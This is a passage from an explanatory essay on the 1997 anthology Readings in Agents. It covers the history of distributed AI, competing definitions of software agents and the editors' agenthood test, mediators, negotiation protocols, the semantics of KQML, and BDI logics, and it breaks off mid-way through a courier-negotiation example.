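# Readings in Agents, the 1997 anthology edited by Michael Huhns and Munindar Singh

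## The study of agents up to 1997 and how the editors defined it

*Readings in Agents* is a 523-page collection of 50 research papers on software agents. Michael N. Huhns and Munindar P. Singh selected the papers, and Morgan Kaufmann published the book in October 1997. Library catalogues sometimes date it to 1998, as does an author note on the editors' 1998 magazine column *All Agents Are Not Created Equal*. In this literature, an agent is roughly a program that perceives, decides and acts with some independence on behalf of a user or an organisation. Researchers disputed the exact meaning in 1997 and still do. A multiagent system consists of several agents that interact, whether or not they share goals.

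### Distributed AI and its anthologies

Work on multiagent systems grew out of distributed artificial intelligence (DAI). DAI researchers wanted to know how several intelligent programs, loosely connected and with no central controller, could solve problems together. The community was tiny when it formed in the early 1980s. Huhns's *Publications* (2025) lists his talks at its fifth workshop, in Connecticut in 1984, and its sixth, in California in 1985.

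In *Software Agents* (1996), Nwana divided distributed AI (DAI) into three branches. In distributed problem solving, cooperating programs share the work of solving one problem, and in parallel AI, AI programs run on many processors at once. Nwana traced software agents to the third branch, research on multiagent systems. The practical reasons for DAI also apply to software agents: modular design, speed from parallel work, and reliability from redundancy.

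Three collections had surveyed DAI before 1997, with overlapping editors. Huhns edited *Distributed Artificial Intelligence* in 1987 and co-wrote a chapter in it on document retrieval. Bond and Gasser's *Readings in Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, also from Morgan Kaufmann, followed in 1988. It had 649 pages, and its opening chapter set out the problems of the field: how to break up and allocate tasks, how agents should interact and in what language, and how to keep the system's overall behaviour coherent. Gasser and Huhns then collected newer research in *Distributed Artificial Intelligence, Volume II* (1989), some of it on the social theory of communication. That volume also includes experiments on blackboard systems, in which programs cooperate by posting partial results to a shared store, according to the chapter list on the bibliography site researchr. Nwana names the 1988 and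 1989 volumes among the major references for the older strand of agent research. Les Gasser, who co-edited both, wrote the foreword to *Readings in Agents*.

### The editors and the Web

Huhns trained as an electrical engineer and was at the University of South Carolina by 1983. Between 1988 and 1992 he wrote several technical reports at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. One of them, from June 1990, is titled "ROI for DAI", so people were evidently asking whether distributed AI would pay.

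Singh came to MCC in June 1989 as a research assistant while studying at the University of Texas, and stayed until July 1995 apart from a year's gap, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His 1993 doctoral thesis was a theory of actions, intentions and communications for multiagent systems. His first joint report with Huhns dates from July 1990. By January 1992 they had written an installation guide for a system of "distributed communicating agents", which suggests that the collaboration produced running software as well as theory. Singh moved to North Carolina State University in August 1995.

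By then agents had become fashionable. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents* (1999), date the start of the vogue in the popular computing press to about five years earlier, around 1994. Huhns and Singh explained the interest in agents by the openness of the Web in *Agents Are Everywhere!* (1997), the first in a series of columns for the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. They wrote that the Web's sources of information differ in kind and appear and disappear without warning, so whatever finds, combines and updates that information has to be flexible. They predicted that agents would be the "glue" that kept such a large system manageable.

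Singh and Huhns (1997), in *Internet-Based Agents*, added a psychological reason for thinking of the parts of a complex system as animate. Doing so lets people draw on their long practice in dealing with other people. This argument supports the metaphor whether or not the programs do anything new, which may partly explain why people used the word "agent" loosely.

### What the book contains

According to the publisher's announcement, *Readings in Agents* opens with Chapter 1, "Agents and Multiagent Systems: Themes, Approaches, and Challenges", the editors' survey of the field, its terms and its history. The papers follow in three chapters: applications, architectures and infrastructure, and models of agency. The editors introduce each of these chapters and discuss why the individual papers matter. The publisher also claimed that the editors had drawn on four research communities (AI, databases,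 distributed computing and programming languages), which would give the book broader sources than a DAI reader. The publisher's claim that agent research was largely speculation before the early 1990s is hard to reconcile with the three earlier collections or with the working systems of the 1980s that the editors liked to cite.

Bradshaw's *Software Agents* (AAAI Press and MIT Press, 1997) was the obvious alternative for anyone buying a book on agents that year. Singh and Huhns listed it next to their own in their recommended general references. It has 18 chapters in 480 pages. The first five are about people, and discuss how they might interact with agents, what character an agent should have, and whether direct control of a program is better than delegation. Projects such as Microsoft's lifelike computer characters come next, and agent programming, communication languages and mobile code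 come only towards the end. None of the three headings in the Huhns and Singh volume concerns the user interface. They cover what agents can do, the machinery that connects them, and theory, in that order. The two books overlap most in their coverage of the machinery.

The opening chapter does not seem to be freely available online, but the editors gave their views on what an agent is in their 1997 columns and in a 1999 paper that grew out of one of those columns.

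### The quarrel over the word

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) gave the fullest comparison of agent definitions from those years. They compared about ten and tested several of them on a program nobody wants to call an agent, a payroll program that reads in hours worked, prints cheques and stops.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counted as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If input is perception and output is action, every program qualifies, including a payroll program. Pattie Maes of MIT required a complex, changing environment and a set of goals, but Franklin and Graesser were not sure that even this excluded a payroll program. IBM's definition had an agent act for a user "with some degree of independence or autonomy". It did not specify how much, so a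 payroll program that started itself on a fixed day of the month might qualify. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required autonomy, timely reaction, initiative and the ability to interact with other agents through some communication language. At the strict end, one definition admitted only systems that act in the real world, which excludes all software.

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs had too. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until it is called again. A spelling checker that waits for a command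 usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat does qualify, which they accepted as a risk of having any definition. They also conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful without further properties, such as learning or mobility.

In *Agents Are Everywhere!*, Huhns and Singh gave a stricter list of their own. They wanted agents to be active and persistent, and to "perceive, reason, act, and communicate". They also wanted agents to be sociable, and complained that nearly all the agents on the Web were not. Their example was a program that visits every florist's site to find the cheapest bouquet, but can't share what it finds with another user's program doing the same search. As a better model they offered Warren, a system for managing a share portfolio built by Katia Sycara and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University.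 In Warren, one agent follows the price of a stock while another watches the newswire for mentions of the company.

Wooldridge and Jennings had already listed sociability as a requirement for agents, but the editors used it in a new way eight months later.

### The agenthood test

In the autumn the editors gave up on defining agents for the time being. Huhns and Singh argued in *The Agent Test* (1997) that people would eventually agree on a definition, as they had for "physics" and "chemistry". In the meantime they proposed a test, under which any system that already holds at least one supposed agent "should change substantively if another reputed agent is added". By this test, a program is not an agent if it would behave no differently with a second copy of itself in the same system.

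Three clarifications came with it:

- A mere slowdown, because two programs now share a processor, does not count as a substantive change. The agents must in some way be aware of each other and adjust.
- The newcomer must have the same architecture and functions as the others, though its goals, knowledge or beliefs may differ. The wording in the authors' manuscript of *The Agent Test*, "another of the reputed agents", makes this plainer than the printed version does.
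- The agents need not communicate, and they need not be autonomous, persistent or intelligent.

The last of these is odd given the January column, in which an agent *must* have persistence and be able to communicate. By September the definition depended only on sociability, and an agent could be sociable without exchanging messages.

The test looks at outward behaviour so that people can check whether a program is an agent without examining its code. This is practical because a company may not want to reveal how its product works, and a buyer may not want to know. The editors compared their proposal to the Turing test, in which a judge decides from conversation alone whether a machine counts as intelligent. Two years later, in a longer treatment, they qualified the comparison, saying that their test doesn't rely on a human judge's impression because one can observe whether the behaviour changes.

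That longer treatment is by Huhns and Singh, in *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood* (1999), and it has the more exact version. A *state* of the environment records its resources, the connections among them, and which of them are open, locked, deleted and so on. A *history* is a sequence of states. A *configuration* is an environment together with the programs running in it, and its *generated set* is the set of all histories it could produce. Some resources are *distinguished*, meaning that they bear on the problem the programs are there to solve. The paper has no symbols, but the idea fits in a line. Write $G(E, P)$ for the generated set of environment $E$ with programs $P$, and $G_D$ for the same histories with everything but the distinguished resources left out. Then a program type X passes if

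$$G_D(E, \{X_1\}) \neq G_D(E, \{X_1, X_2\})$$

and if no adjustment of the environment alone could have caused the difference.

This assumes that the program can be separated from its environment and that enough of both can be observed. It also assumes that the environment does not improve on its own, since spontaneous events, such as a file locking or a processor overloading, usually make things worse. Finally, it assumes that the environment does not falsely indicate the presence of other agents, because a program would then react to agents that are not there.

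The editors' favourite example, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, shows the procedure. In 1983, Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill described this network of sensing agents that track vehicles. Suppose one agent, A, is alone and its sensor data suggest two vehicles, a real lorry and a "ghost" caused by noise.

1. Choose the distinguished resource. A's list of vehicle tracks is the natural one; the load on A's processor is not.
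2. Run A alone. It has nothing to check its readings against, and in some histories the ghost stays on the list.
3. Add B, a sensing agent of the same type whose area overlaps with A's. The two exchange possible locations, partial paths and raw data. B has seen the lorry and no second vehicle, and A drops the ghost.
4. Compare. A's list now has a different course.
5. Ask whether the environment could have done this alone. A busier processor might delay the list, but it would not pick out the false track and remove it, and the editors have assumed that environments do not spontaneously reduce disorder.

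So the sensing agents pass, and so does Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system in which specialised programs post hypotheses about an utterance to a blackboard, because an extra program changes what the others find there. Huhns and Singh also pass the agents in Warren, as well as delivery agents that negotiate who carries which goods, since a newcomer alters the bargaining. Mail daemons (the background programs that forward e-mail), spreadsheets and simple Java applets fail, as do some programs that fetch Web documents for a user. A second fetching program would do exactly what the first does, and the user would get two copies of everything.

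All this applies to agents that respond to their own kind, which the 1999 paper calls *autosocial*. Testing *heterosocial* agents, which respond to other kinds, requires three configurations: X alone, Y alone, and both together. Both agents pass if the joint configuration differs from each of the others. This test rests on the paper's symmetry thesis, that if A is an agent because it interacts socially with B, then B is social too because it interacts with A. The relation is not transitive. A buyer's agent might haggle with a seller's agent, and the seller's agent with a haulier's, though the buyer's and haulier's agents never deal with each other.

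### Does the test draw the line in the right place?

The informal and formal tests disagree about the document fetchers. The user's folder of documents surely bears on the problem, so it ought to be a distinguished resource, and adding a second fetcher changes its history by filling it with duplicates. Read literally, the formal version therefore passes the programs that the informal version was meant to fail. One could reply that a faulty environment might duplicate files by itself, which would disqualify the change, but the paper does not develop this reply. The better repair is probably to compare what the *first* program does with and without the second, since its searches are the same either way. The heterosocial version needs the same repair, because two programs that ignore each other, one writing to file *a* and the other to file *b*, jointly produce a history that neither produces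 alone.

With this repair, the test still admits some programs that nobody would call agents. Many ordinary desktop programs, including some word processors, check at start-up whether another copy is running. If one is, the new copy passes it the file the user wanted to open and quits, and the older copy opens the file. Each copy has recognised the other and adjusted, without any deadlock or slowdown.

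The distinction between social contact and mere interference is also less clear than the editors suggest. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that compresses and backs up files in a Unix file system. A second Sumpy would find some of the files already compressed and, presumably, leave them alone. This could be a social adjustment or just an accident of sharing a file system. The programs in Hearsay-II affect one another in much the same way, through what they leave in a common store, and the editors count those as agents. Anyone applying the editors' test must first decide whether the store is part of the problem or part of the infrastructure, and that decision can determine whether the programs count as agents.

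The editors' definition may also exclude useful agents that work alone. A robot exploring a place where it will never meet another robot may perceive, plan and act for months, yet it doesn't meet the definition if its designers gave it no way to recognize a second robot as anything but an obstacle. In *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents* (1999), Huhns and Stephens granted that an agent can sometimes operate usefully by itself, but held that the networking of computers was making such situations rare. That is a fair reason for studying agents in groups, but the lone robot is still an agent.

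Both objections lose some force because the editors never promised a definition. Huhns and Singh called the test a filter, and said that passing it might be a necessary condition for agenthood, a sufficient one, or neither. But in the same paper they write that the test can serve as a sufficient condition, which makes the word processor a counterexample. They also declare that the document fetchers "are not agents" because they fail, which follows only if passing is necessary, and that makes the lone robot a counterexample. The test seems most useful for a narrower purpose, finding out whether a program sold as an agent would gain anything from the presence of others like it. It usefully showed that the florist-visiting programs of 1997 would not.

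### Later attempts at a definition

The field still has no agreed definition of "agent", although the editors expected one. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper on "actors" and cites a 1995 warning by Wooldridge and Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made the problem worse. Researchers now use the same word for a chain of language models that reaches medical decisions and for a program that learns to play hide and seek, and tests built for one kind of agent may be of little use for evaluating the other.

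Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and acting in several steps, and keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Simple chatbots and classifiers do not meet the requirements. A language model with access to outside tools may qualify, depending on how its builders have set it up. Bent argues that using the word "agent" loosely now does more harm than good, in reply to those who think it leaves more room for new ideas.

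Bent's three requirements don't mention other agents. A standard robot vacuum cleaner meets them even when it is alone in a flat, at the threshold level for its goals and the intermediate level for autonomy. Two of them in the same flat would both fail the 1997 test unless their makers had linked them, because each would treat the other as an obstacle. Bent's scheme has a drawback that the editors had wanted to avoid, though, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a system keeps a lasting representation of its surroundings. Bent accepts that two systems of similar design can fall on different sides of the line because of implementation details. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has since set another minimum, of five elements. However capable a system is, if it lacks any one of them it may react, execute or optimise, but it is not an agent.

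## The papers on applications and infrastructure

About 31 of the 50 papers in *Readings in Agents* are in the chapters on applications and on architectures and infrastructure. The applications include systems for companies and engineering teams, programs that find information, personal assistants and animated characters. The infrastructure papers cover architectures, shared vocabularies, communication languages, mobile agents (programs that move from one computer to another while they run), and payment and trust. The boundary between the two chapters is loose. For example, *2.2 Internet and Information Access* (1998), a group of papers by Etzioni, Weld and colleagues that starts on page 75, includes a system for querying several databases and a matchmaking service. Either could have gone under infrastructure.

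### Finding and combining data

Planning a shipment may require a port database, a weather forecast and a freight schedule, and these may describe the same places and dates in different ways. In *Mediators in the architecture of future information systems*, Wiederhold (1992) proposed programs called mediators that would sit between people's workstations and the databases and deal with such mismatches.

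Wiederhold (1991), in *The Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Information Systems*, had already set out the design in three layers. Databases and simulations form the bottom layer, and the applications people use to make decisions form the top one. The mediators are in the middle layer, and each handles one subject and is maintained by specialists in it. Wiederhold wanted many small mediators because the large rule-based AI programs of the time became very hard to manage beyond about 10,000 rules. Each mediator would also use a single ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets different programs give the same terms the same meaning.

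Wiederhold gave mediators four main tasks. *Focusing* means arranging or ranking results so that the important ones stand out. *Pruning* means dropping bad options early. In a search for routes from San Francisco to Knoxville, a mediator can discard any route with a single leg that costs more than the best complete trip found so far. *Reduction* means summarising, such as turning years of records into one forecast. *Fusion*, which combines data from different sources, seems the hardest. If one source lists towns and another lists postcodes, some matches will be uncertain, and ignoring an uncertain match could be dangerous when the record concerns hazardous material and the town's residents need a warning. Wiederhold could point to many programs that did one of these tasks, but none that did all four.

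SIMS, from the Information Sciences Institute in California, carried out part of this plan. Database designers who wanted to query several databases together usually tried to merge the databases' formal layouts into one. Arens, Knoblock and Shen (1996) pointed out in *Query reformulation for dynamic information integration* that this is difficult and may have to be repeated whenever a source changes or a new one appears. SIMS instead uses a fixed model of the subject area. Each source is described in the model's terms, and users ask their questions in the same terms, so a new source needs only a new description.

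*Query processing in the SIMS information mediator* (1996), by Arens, Hsu and Knoblock, describes how SIMS processes a query. Suppose a planner asks which ports are deep enough for tankers. SIMS first selects sources according to what they contain and whether they are available. It then draws up an ordered plan to fetch the tankers, fetch the ports and compare the depths. Finally, it uses regularities in the data to reduce the work. If every tanker in the ship database has a draught of at least 10 metres, SIMS can leave shallower ports out of the request, because no tanker could use them. The answer is the same, and there is much less data to move and compare. If someone later adds a tanker with a smaller draught, the rule no longer holds and the shortened query may miss a port.

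SIMS still needed someone to describe the sources to it. With matchmaking, the providers of information describe themselves. The paper on this in the anthology is by Daniel Kuokka and Larry Harada of Lockheed, and is probably a version of their *Matchmaking for Information Agents* (1995). In a companion paper, *Supporting Information Retrieval via Matchmaking* (1995), they describe the service as a partnership. Providers send a matchmaker advertisements for the information they have, consumers send it requests, and the matchmaker looks for pairs that fit. It can then help in several ways:

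- It can *recommend* a provider, which the consumer then contacts directly.
- It can *recruit* a provider, by forwarding the request and having the answer go straight to the consumer.
- It can act as a *broker*, and pass on both the request and the answer.

Lockheed used a matchmaker in a prototype for selling satellite images. Image suppliers advertised the region, resolution, spectral bands and cloud cover of their pictures, and withdrew or changed the advertisements as the satellites moved. This let the matchmaker suggest a supplier before the satellite had taken the picture. But an advertisement only approximates what a provider has, so the matchmaker can propose useless matches and miss good ones. Kuokka and Harada cite as evidence that several projects quickly adopted their two matchmakers, but they give no figures for how often the matches were right.

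InfoSleuth, which researchers at the editors' former employer MCC described in 1997, combined these ideas. Each database has an agent that advertises the database's contents to brokers using a shared ontology. When a query arrives, other agents find the database agents through the brokers. An application can therefore use a database that its programmers didn't know about.

### Contracts between self-interested agents

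Mediators and matchmakers work best when agents cooperate, but Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser's 1995 paper on automated negotiation deals with agents that may work for competing companies. It extends the contract net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it and the announcer awards it. Reid Smith designed the contract net around 1980 for cooperating programs, which needed no payment for taking on work. Self-interested agents need payment, so each has to calculate what a task is worth to it.

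The calculation uses marginal cost, the difference that one task makes to an agent's total costs. Suppose haulier A's deliveries cost 100 in all and would cost 70 without a certain parcel. Haulier B's deliveries cost 80 and would cost 92 with the parcel. Transferring it saves A 30 and costs B 12, so any payment from A to B between 12 and 30 leaves both better off. At a price of 20, A gains 10, B gains 8, and the total cost falls from 180 to 162. Sandholm had built TRACONET on this principle in 1990. Each program in it represented one freight company and could pass on tasks that it had accepted from others.

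Trading one task at a time can stall before the companies reach the cheapest arrangement. Say A has two parcels for the same remote town, and delivering both costs it 50. Giving away one saves A only 5, because its van still has to make the trip. B could deliver one for 20 or both for 25. The two companies therefore can't agree on a price for one parcel, but both gain if A pays B between 25 and 50 to take the pair. To allow such deals, Sandholm added contracts that bundle tasks, swap them or involve more than two agents. A contract type that combines all of these guarantees the cheapest overall allocation after a finite number of deals. With many agents and tasks, though, even finding one profitable deal of this kind could take an impractical amount of computing.

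Circumstances also change after a deal. If contracts are binding, a haulier who gets a better offer the next day has to turn it down. Sandholm and Lesser let the parties agree in advance on penalties that either side can pay to leave the contract. Suppose B has agreed to carry the single parcel for 20 and expects to gain 8. A new customer then offers B work that would bring a profit of 25 but needs the same van. If the penalty is 10, B pays it to A, takes the new work and ends up with 15. A delivers the parcel itself at the original cost and, with the 10 from B, is exactly as well off as it would have been under the contract. If A had meanwhile filled its own van, 10 would not be enough to compensate it.

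Under this arrangement, if both sides want to leave, each may wait, hoping the other will leave first and pay. Sandholm found that the option to leave still raises both parties' expected gains and makes possible some deals that no binding contract could. In *eMediator* (1999), Sandholm later described an electronic commerce server with a module that calculates the best price and penalties for such contracts.

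### Giving messages a meaning

Agents need a language to bid or advertise in. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a US research programme that began around 1990. The anthology reprints a progress report on the programme. According to Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, the programme separated the attitude a message expresses from the statement it is about and from the vocabulary of that statement. KQML handles only the attitude. In one of their examples, an agent asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The message type is "ask-one", and other fields give the sender, the receiver, the language of the question, the ontology and an identifier that the reply has to repeat. The question can be in any language, since KQML software ignores it except to find where it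 ends.

KQML's message types follow the theory of speech acts, which treats utterances such as telling, asking and promising as actions. For several years the language had only an informal, partial account of what each type meant. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (1998), a reprint of a 1997 conference paper by Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin, defines the types through conditions on the "mental states" of the sender and receiver. A program "believes" a statement only in the sense that the statement is in its data or the program can prove it. Labrou and Finin present this as a way of viewing an agent and do not claim that it has a mind.

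In their example, agent A wants to find out from agent B whether Adam and Eve are spouses. Call that statement X.

| Message | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| B sends A an *advertise* | B intends to process a question about X from A | A knows that B intends to |
| A sends B an *ask-if* | A wants to know whether B believes X, and knows that B will process the question | B knows that A wants to know |
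| B sends A a *tell* | B believes X, and knows that A wants to know | A knows that B believes X |

Each message creates the conditions for the next. In symbols, B may send the *tell* only if

$$\text{Bel}(B,X)\;\wedge\;\text{Know}(B,\text{Want}(A,\text{Know}(A,S)))$$

where $S$ is either $\text{Bel}(B,X)$ or its negation. (The printed definition has $S$ refer to the receiver's beliefs instead of the sender's. This looks like a slip, because an *ask-if* would then not establish the condition.) A ends up knowing that B believes X, which isn't the same as believing X. What A does with this knowledge is up to A.

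The conditions also determine which conversations make sense. Labrou and Finin wrote a grammar that treats messages as words. An *advertise* can open a conversation, but a *tell* can't, because an earlier message has to establish that the receiver wants the information. The grammar also checks details, such as whether a reply has the right identifier and concerns the same statement as the question. They suggested using it to build a monitor that would make sure an agent held only valid conversations. But the grammar doesn't define when a conversation is complete, and it accepts an *advertise* followed by an *ask-if* even if no reply comes. The monitor could therefore catch a wrong reply, but it would need another rule to catch a missing one.

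When agent A asks a broker to put a question to a suitable agent, the broker wraps the answer in a *forward* message. If the answer is X, A learns that some agent believes X but not which one, and can't conclude that the broker believes it. The agent that answered doesn't know that A was asking.

The scheme has drawbacks, most of which Labrou and Finin openly accept. An agent can't volunteer information, so they suggest a separate "proactive-tell" with no condition about what the receiver wants. They also decline to define wanting and intending exactly, so if A tells B that X is true and later that X implies Y, B can't infer from the KQML rules alone that A believes Y. In return, programmers can use the language without adopting any one theory of agents, which seems a good tradeoff for a language meant to connect very different programs.

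### Mental states or social commitments

The anthology also reprints Singh's *A semantics for speech acts* (1993), which relates the success of a speech act to the intentions, abilities and actions of those involved. On this kind of account, an order to close a door succeeds if the hearer knows how to close it and does so intentionally, but not if the wind blows it shut. Labrou and Finin contrast their method with Singh's, which first builds a formal model of an agent and then uses it to define the speech acts.

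In December 1998, fourteen months after the anthology appeared, Singh argued in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* that the meaning of messages should rest on social commitments, because nobody can check an agent's mental states from outside. For example, a stock server that tells a customer IBM is trading at 114 breaks KQML's rules if it doesn't believe this, but the customer can't find out what it believes. If the message instead commits the server to the truth of the price, the customer can check the price against the exchange's records and hold the server's owner responsible if it is wrong. The paper won an award for influential papers in 2016, according to Academia Europaea's *Munindar Singh*.

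Singh was right on the narrow point about checking, and people who like mental-state definitions agree. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the example of an old program inside a wrapper that sends KQML messages. It's hard to say what such a program believes, let alone whether it means what it sends. The paper therefore applies the definitions within a single programming language for agents, AgentSpeak. Beliefs and goals are explicit parts of an AgentSpeak program, so a definition can specify exactly how a message changes them.

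That is a good case for using mental states to guide design. A programmer has to decide when an agent should ask, when it should answer and what it should store afterwards, and a rule about commitments leaves much of this open. But mental states don't help a customer whose supplier keeps its code secret. Singh's proposal seems the better basis for dealings between strangers on an open network, where the editors expected agents to matter most.

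Labrou and Finin themselves later moved some way towards observable behaviour. In their review of the field, they call semantics the least important concern for people who build agent systems. The logics behind the definitions often had no efficient implementation, so programmers followed their own intuitions about what "tell" meant. Even systems that used the same language often failed to work together, because they differed on practical matters such as how to name and register agents. Labrou and Finin thought agreed conversations might be more useful, since these concern the messages an agent sends and not its internal workings.

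### KQML and the protocols of the 2020s

KQML's main successor was the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body. It kept KQML's syntax, changed the formal definitions and added standard conversations, including the contract net. Neither language spread to today's agents built on large language models, as *Coral Protocol* (2025) notes. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) cites KQML's lack of formal definitions and its heavy XML-style encoding as reasons. The first reason fits KQML's early years, but the second is hard to accept because KQML used a compact notation borrowed from the programming language Lisp, and Labrou and Finin recommended XML as an improvement.

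Builders of agent systems now often combine two newer protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, connects a language model to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), from April 2025, lets one agent pass a task to another. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, names two features of the FIPA language as direct conceptual ancestors of the way A2A handles a task. These are the separation of a message's type from its content and the contract net. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites KQML too, along with a later paper by Singh on social semantics.

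The new protocols have mostly dropped the attempt to define meaning. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a travel agent that sends a booking agent a request for a flight to New York. The message has the correct form, but nothing in the protocol ensures that both agents mean the same thing by "New York" or by booking a flight. KQML had the same problem, because each message named an ontology but nothing checked that the receiver understood it. A language model can usually make a sensible guess, which probably explains why builders manage without a formal vocabulary, but two models can still guess differently without the protocol detecting it.

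*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the change as a trade-off. FIPA's language could express more, but it tied agents to particular platforms and a central directory, which were poorly suited to the open Web. The paper also finds that neither MCP nor A2A has built-in support for trust, pricing or accountability. The editors of *Readings in Agents* had counted payment and trust as part of the infrastructure agents need.

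### Mobile agents

The mobile-agent papers proposed that a program could travel to the data instead of fetching it over a slow network. A user would send an agent out, disconnect, and collect the results later. Sandholm's eMediator shows how this might work for auctions. The user fills in a Web form, and the system generates a program that runs on or near the auction's computer. The program can bid there without network delays or move on to other auction sites. The auction house needs a secure environment for these programs because strangers sent them.

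Mobile agents didn't become a normal way to build network software. MCP and A2A send messages between programs that stay where they are. Much of the original motive is gone, because networks are faster and a user who wants a program to keep working overnight can run it on a rented server. Code does travel when a browser loads a Web page, but in the opposite direction, from the site to the user's machine, where the browser strictly limits what it can do.

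## The papers on models of agency

The remaining papers in the anthology, about 19, cover theory and fall into five groups: models of a single rational agent, negotiation and markets, societies of agents, cooperation, and learning. The groups overlap. For example, a university course list titled *Readings* assigns the chapter's section 4.3 under communication, coordination and cooperation.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

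The chapter opens with *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that intentions are partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out, and that they can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff formalized his view as a logic.

Four years later, Rao and Georgeff gave a practical reason for intentions in *BDI Agents*. Their example is a system that sequences aircraft for landing while the wind keeps changing. If the system reconsiders everything at each change, it wastes time and its answer may be out of date when it arrives. If it never reconsiders, it may follow a plan that no longer works. Storing the chosen plan as an intention lets the system keep it until something important changes. Their own system of this kind, OASIS, was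 then undergoing tests at Sydney airport.

The logic represents a possible world as a tree with one past and many futures. Suppose Ana has a toothache and wants a filling. The branches of a tree are the things she could choose to do, such as phoning the dentist or taking painkillers. She also doesn't know whether the dentist has a free slot today, so the logic uses separate trees for the world in which there is a slot and the world in which there isn't. Ana believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible.

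Ana's goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds. A goal world keeps only the futures she wants, and an intention world keeps only those she has committed to. Every belief world must contain a goal world, and every goal world must contain an intention world. Ana therefore can't have the goal of getting a filling unless she believes that some course of action could lead to one. Even the world where the dentist is fully booked today must have a branch on which she gets her filling another day.

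The reverse does not hold, because a goal world need not lie inside any belief world. Rao and Georgeff use this to deal with side effects. Ana may believe that fillings always hurt, and intend to have one, without intending to be in pain. In an earlier logic by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, the goal worlds were a subset of the belief worlds, so an agent had to adopt as a goal anything it believed to be inevitable. Rao and Georgeff avoid this, but Ana escapes the goal of being in pain only because her goals include a world with painless fillings, which she doesn't believe is possible. Their agents also believe, want and intend every logical truth, a problem that Rao and Georgeff acknowledge but don't solve.

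The logic can also express how stubborn an agent is. Let $\varphi$ be "the tooth is filled", $\Diamond$ "at some time", $\mathsf{U}$ "until" and $\supset$ "implies". "Inevitable" means on every branch and "optional" means on at least one. All three kinds of commitment then have the form

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\supset \text{inevitable}\,[\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\;\mathsf{U}\;R]$$

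and differ only in $R$, the condition that releases the agent.

| Commitment | Release condition $R$ | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | $\text{BEL}(\varphi)$ | Keeps trying until she believes the tooth is filled, and refuses to believe that it can't be |
| Single-minded | $\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi)$ | Gives up if she no longer believes a filling is possible, but won't reconsider whether she wants one |
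| Open-minded | $\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi)$ | Also gives up if her goals change, for instance if she decides to have the tooth out |

Another axiom forbids an agent to hold an intention forever. Together with blind commitment, it implies that Ana will eventually believe that her tooth is filled, even if no dentist ever treats her. Rao and Georgeff admit that this theorem is less useful than one would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They prove a more useful result for single-minded agents. If such an agent does only what it intends, and doesn't lose its beliefs about where its actions will lead, it will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are also true, it will in fact succeed.

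Yoav Shoham's agent-oriented programming makes mental states part of the programming language. A programmer specifies what an agent believes, what it can do and what it has committed to. Rules then determine which new commitments the agent makes, based on its beliefs and the messages it receives, such as requests.

### Rules that make lying pointless

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic covers the actions of one agent at a time. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied many agents that are built by rival companies and work for their owners. No company can control how its rivals build their agents, but all of them can agree on rules for how the agents deal with each other. The anthology reprints a 1994 magazine article on this work (pages 353 to 370, according to a list of papers at Hebrew University).

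The introductory example is a telephone auction in which a caller's phone collects bids from three carriers and picks the lowest. If the caller pays the winner's own bid, a carrier that could profitably charge 18 cents a minute has reason to guess at its rivals' bids and ask for 21. It may then lose the call to a carrier with higher costs. If the caller instead pays the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects only whether it wins, so it has no reason to bid more than 18. If the next-lowest bid is 20, the caller pays 2 cents a minute more than the lowest bid, but the carriers no longer gain anything by spying on each other.

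Sharing out work is harder. Suppose two couriers, A and B, work from a depot on a ring road 8 km long. A has parcels for the 1 km and 5 km marks, and B has one for the 4 km mark. Each wants only to drive as short a distance as possible, and both must return to the depot. Alone, each would drive 8 km. One van could deliver everything in a single 8 km lap, so honest couriers would toss a coin to decide who drives it, and each would drive 4 km on average.

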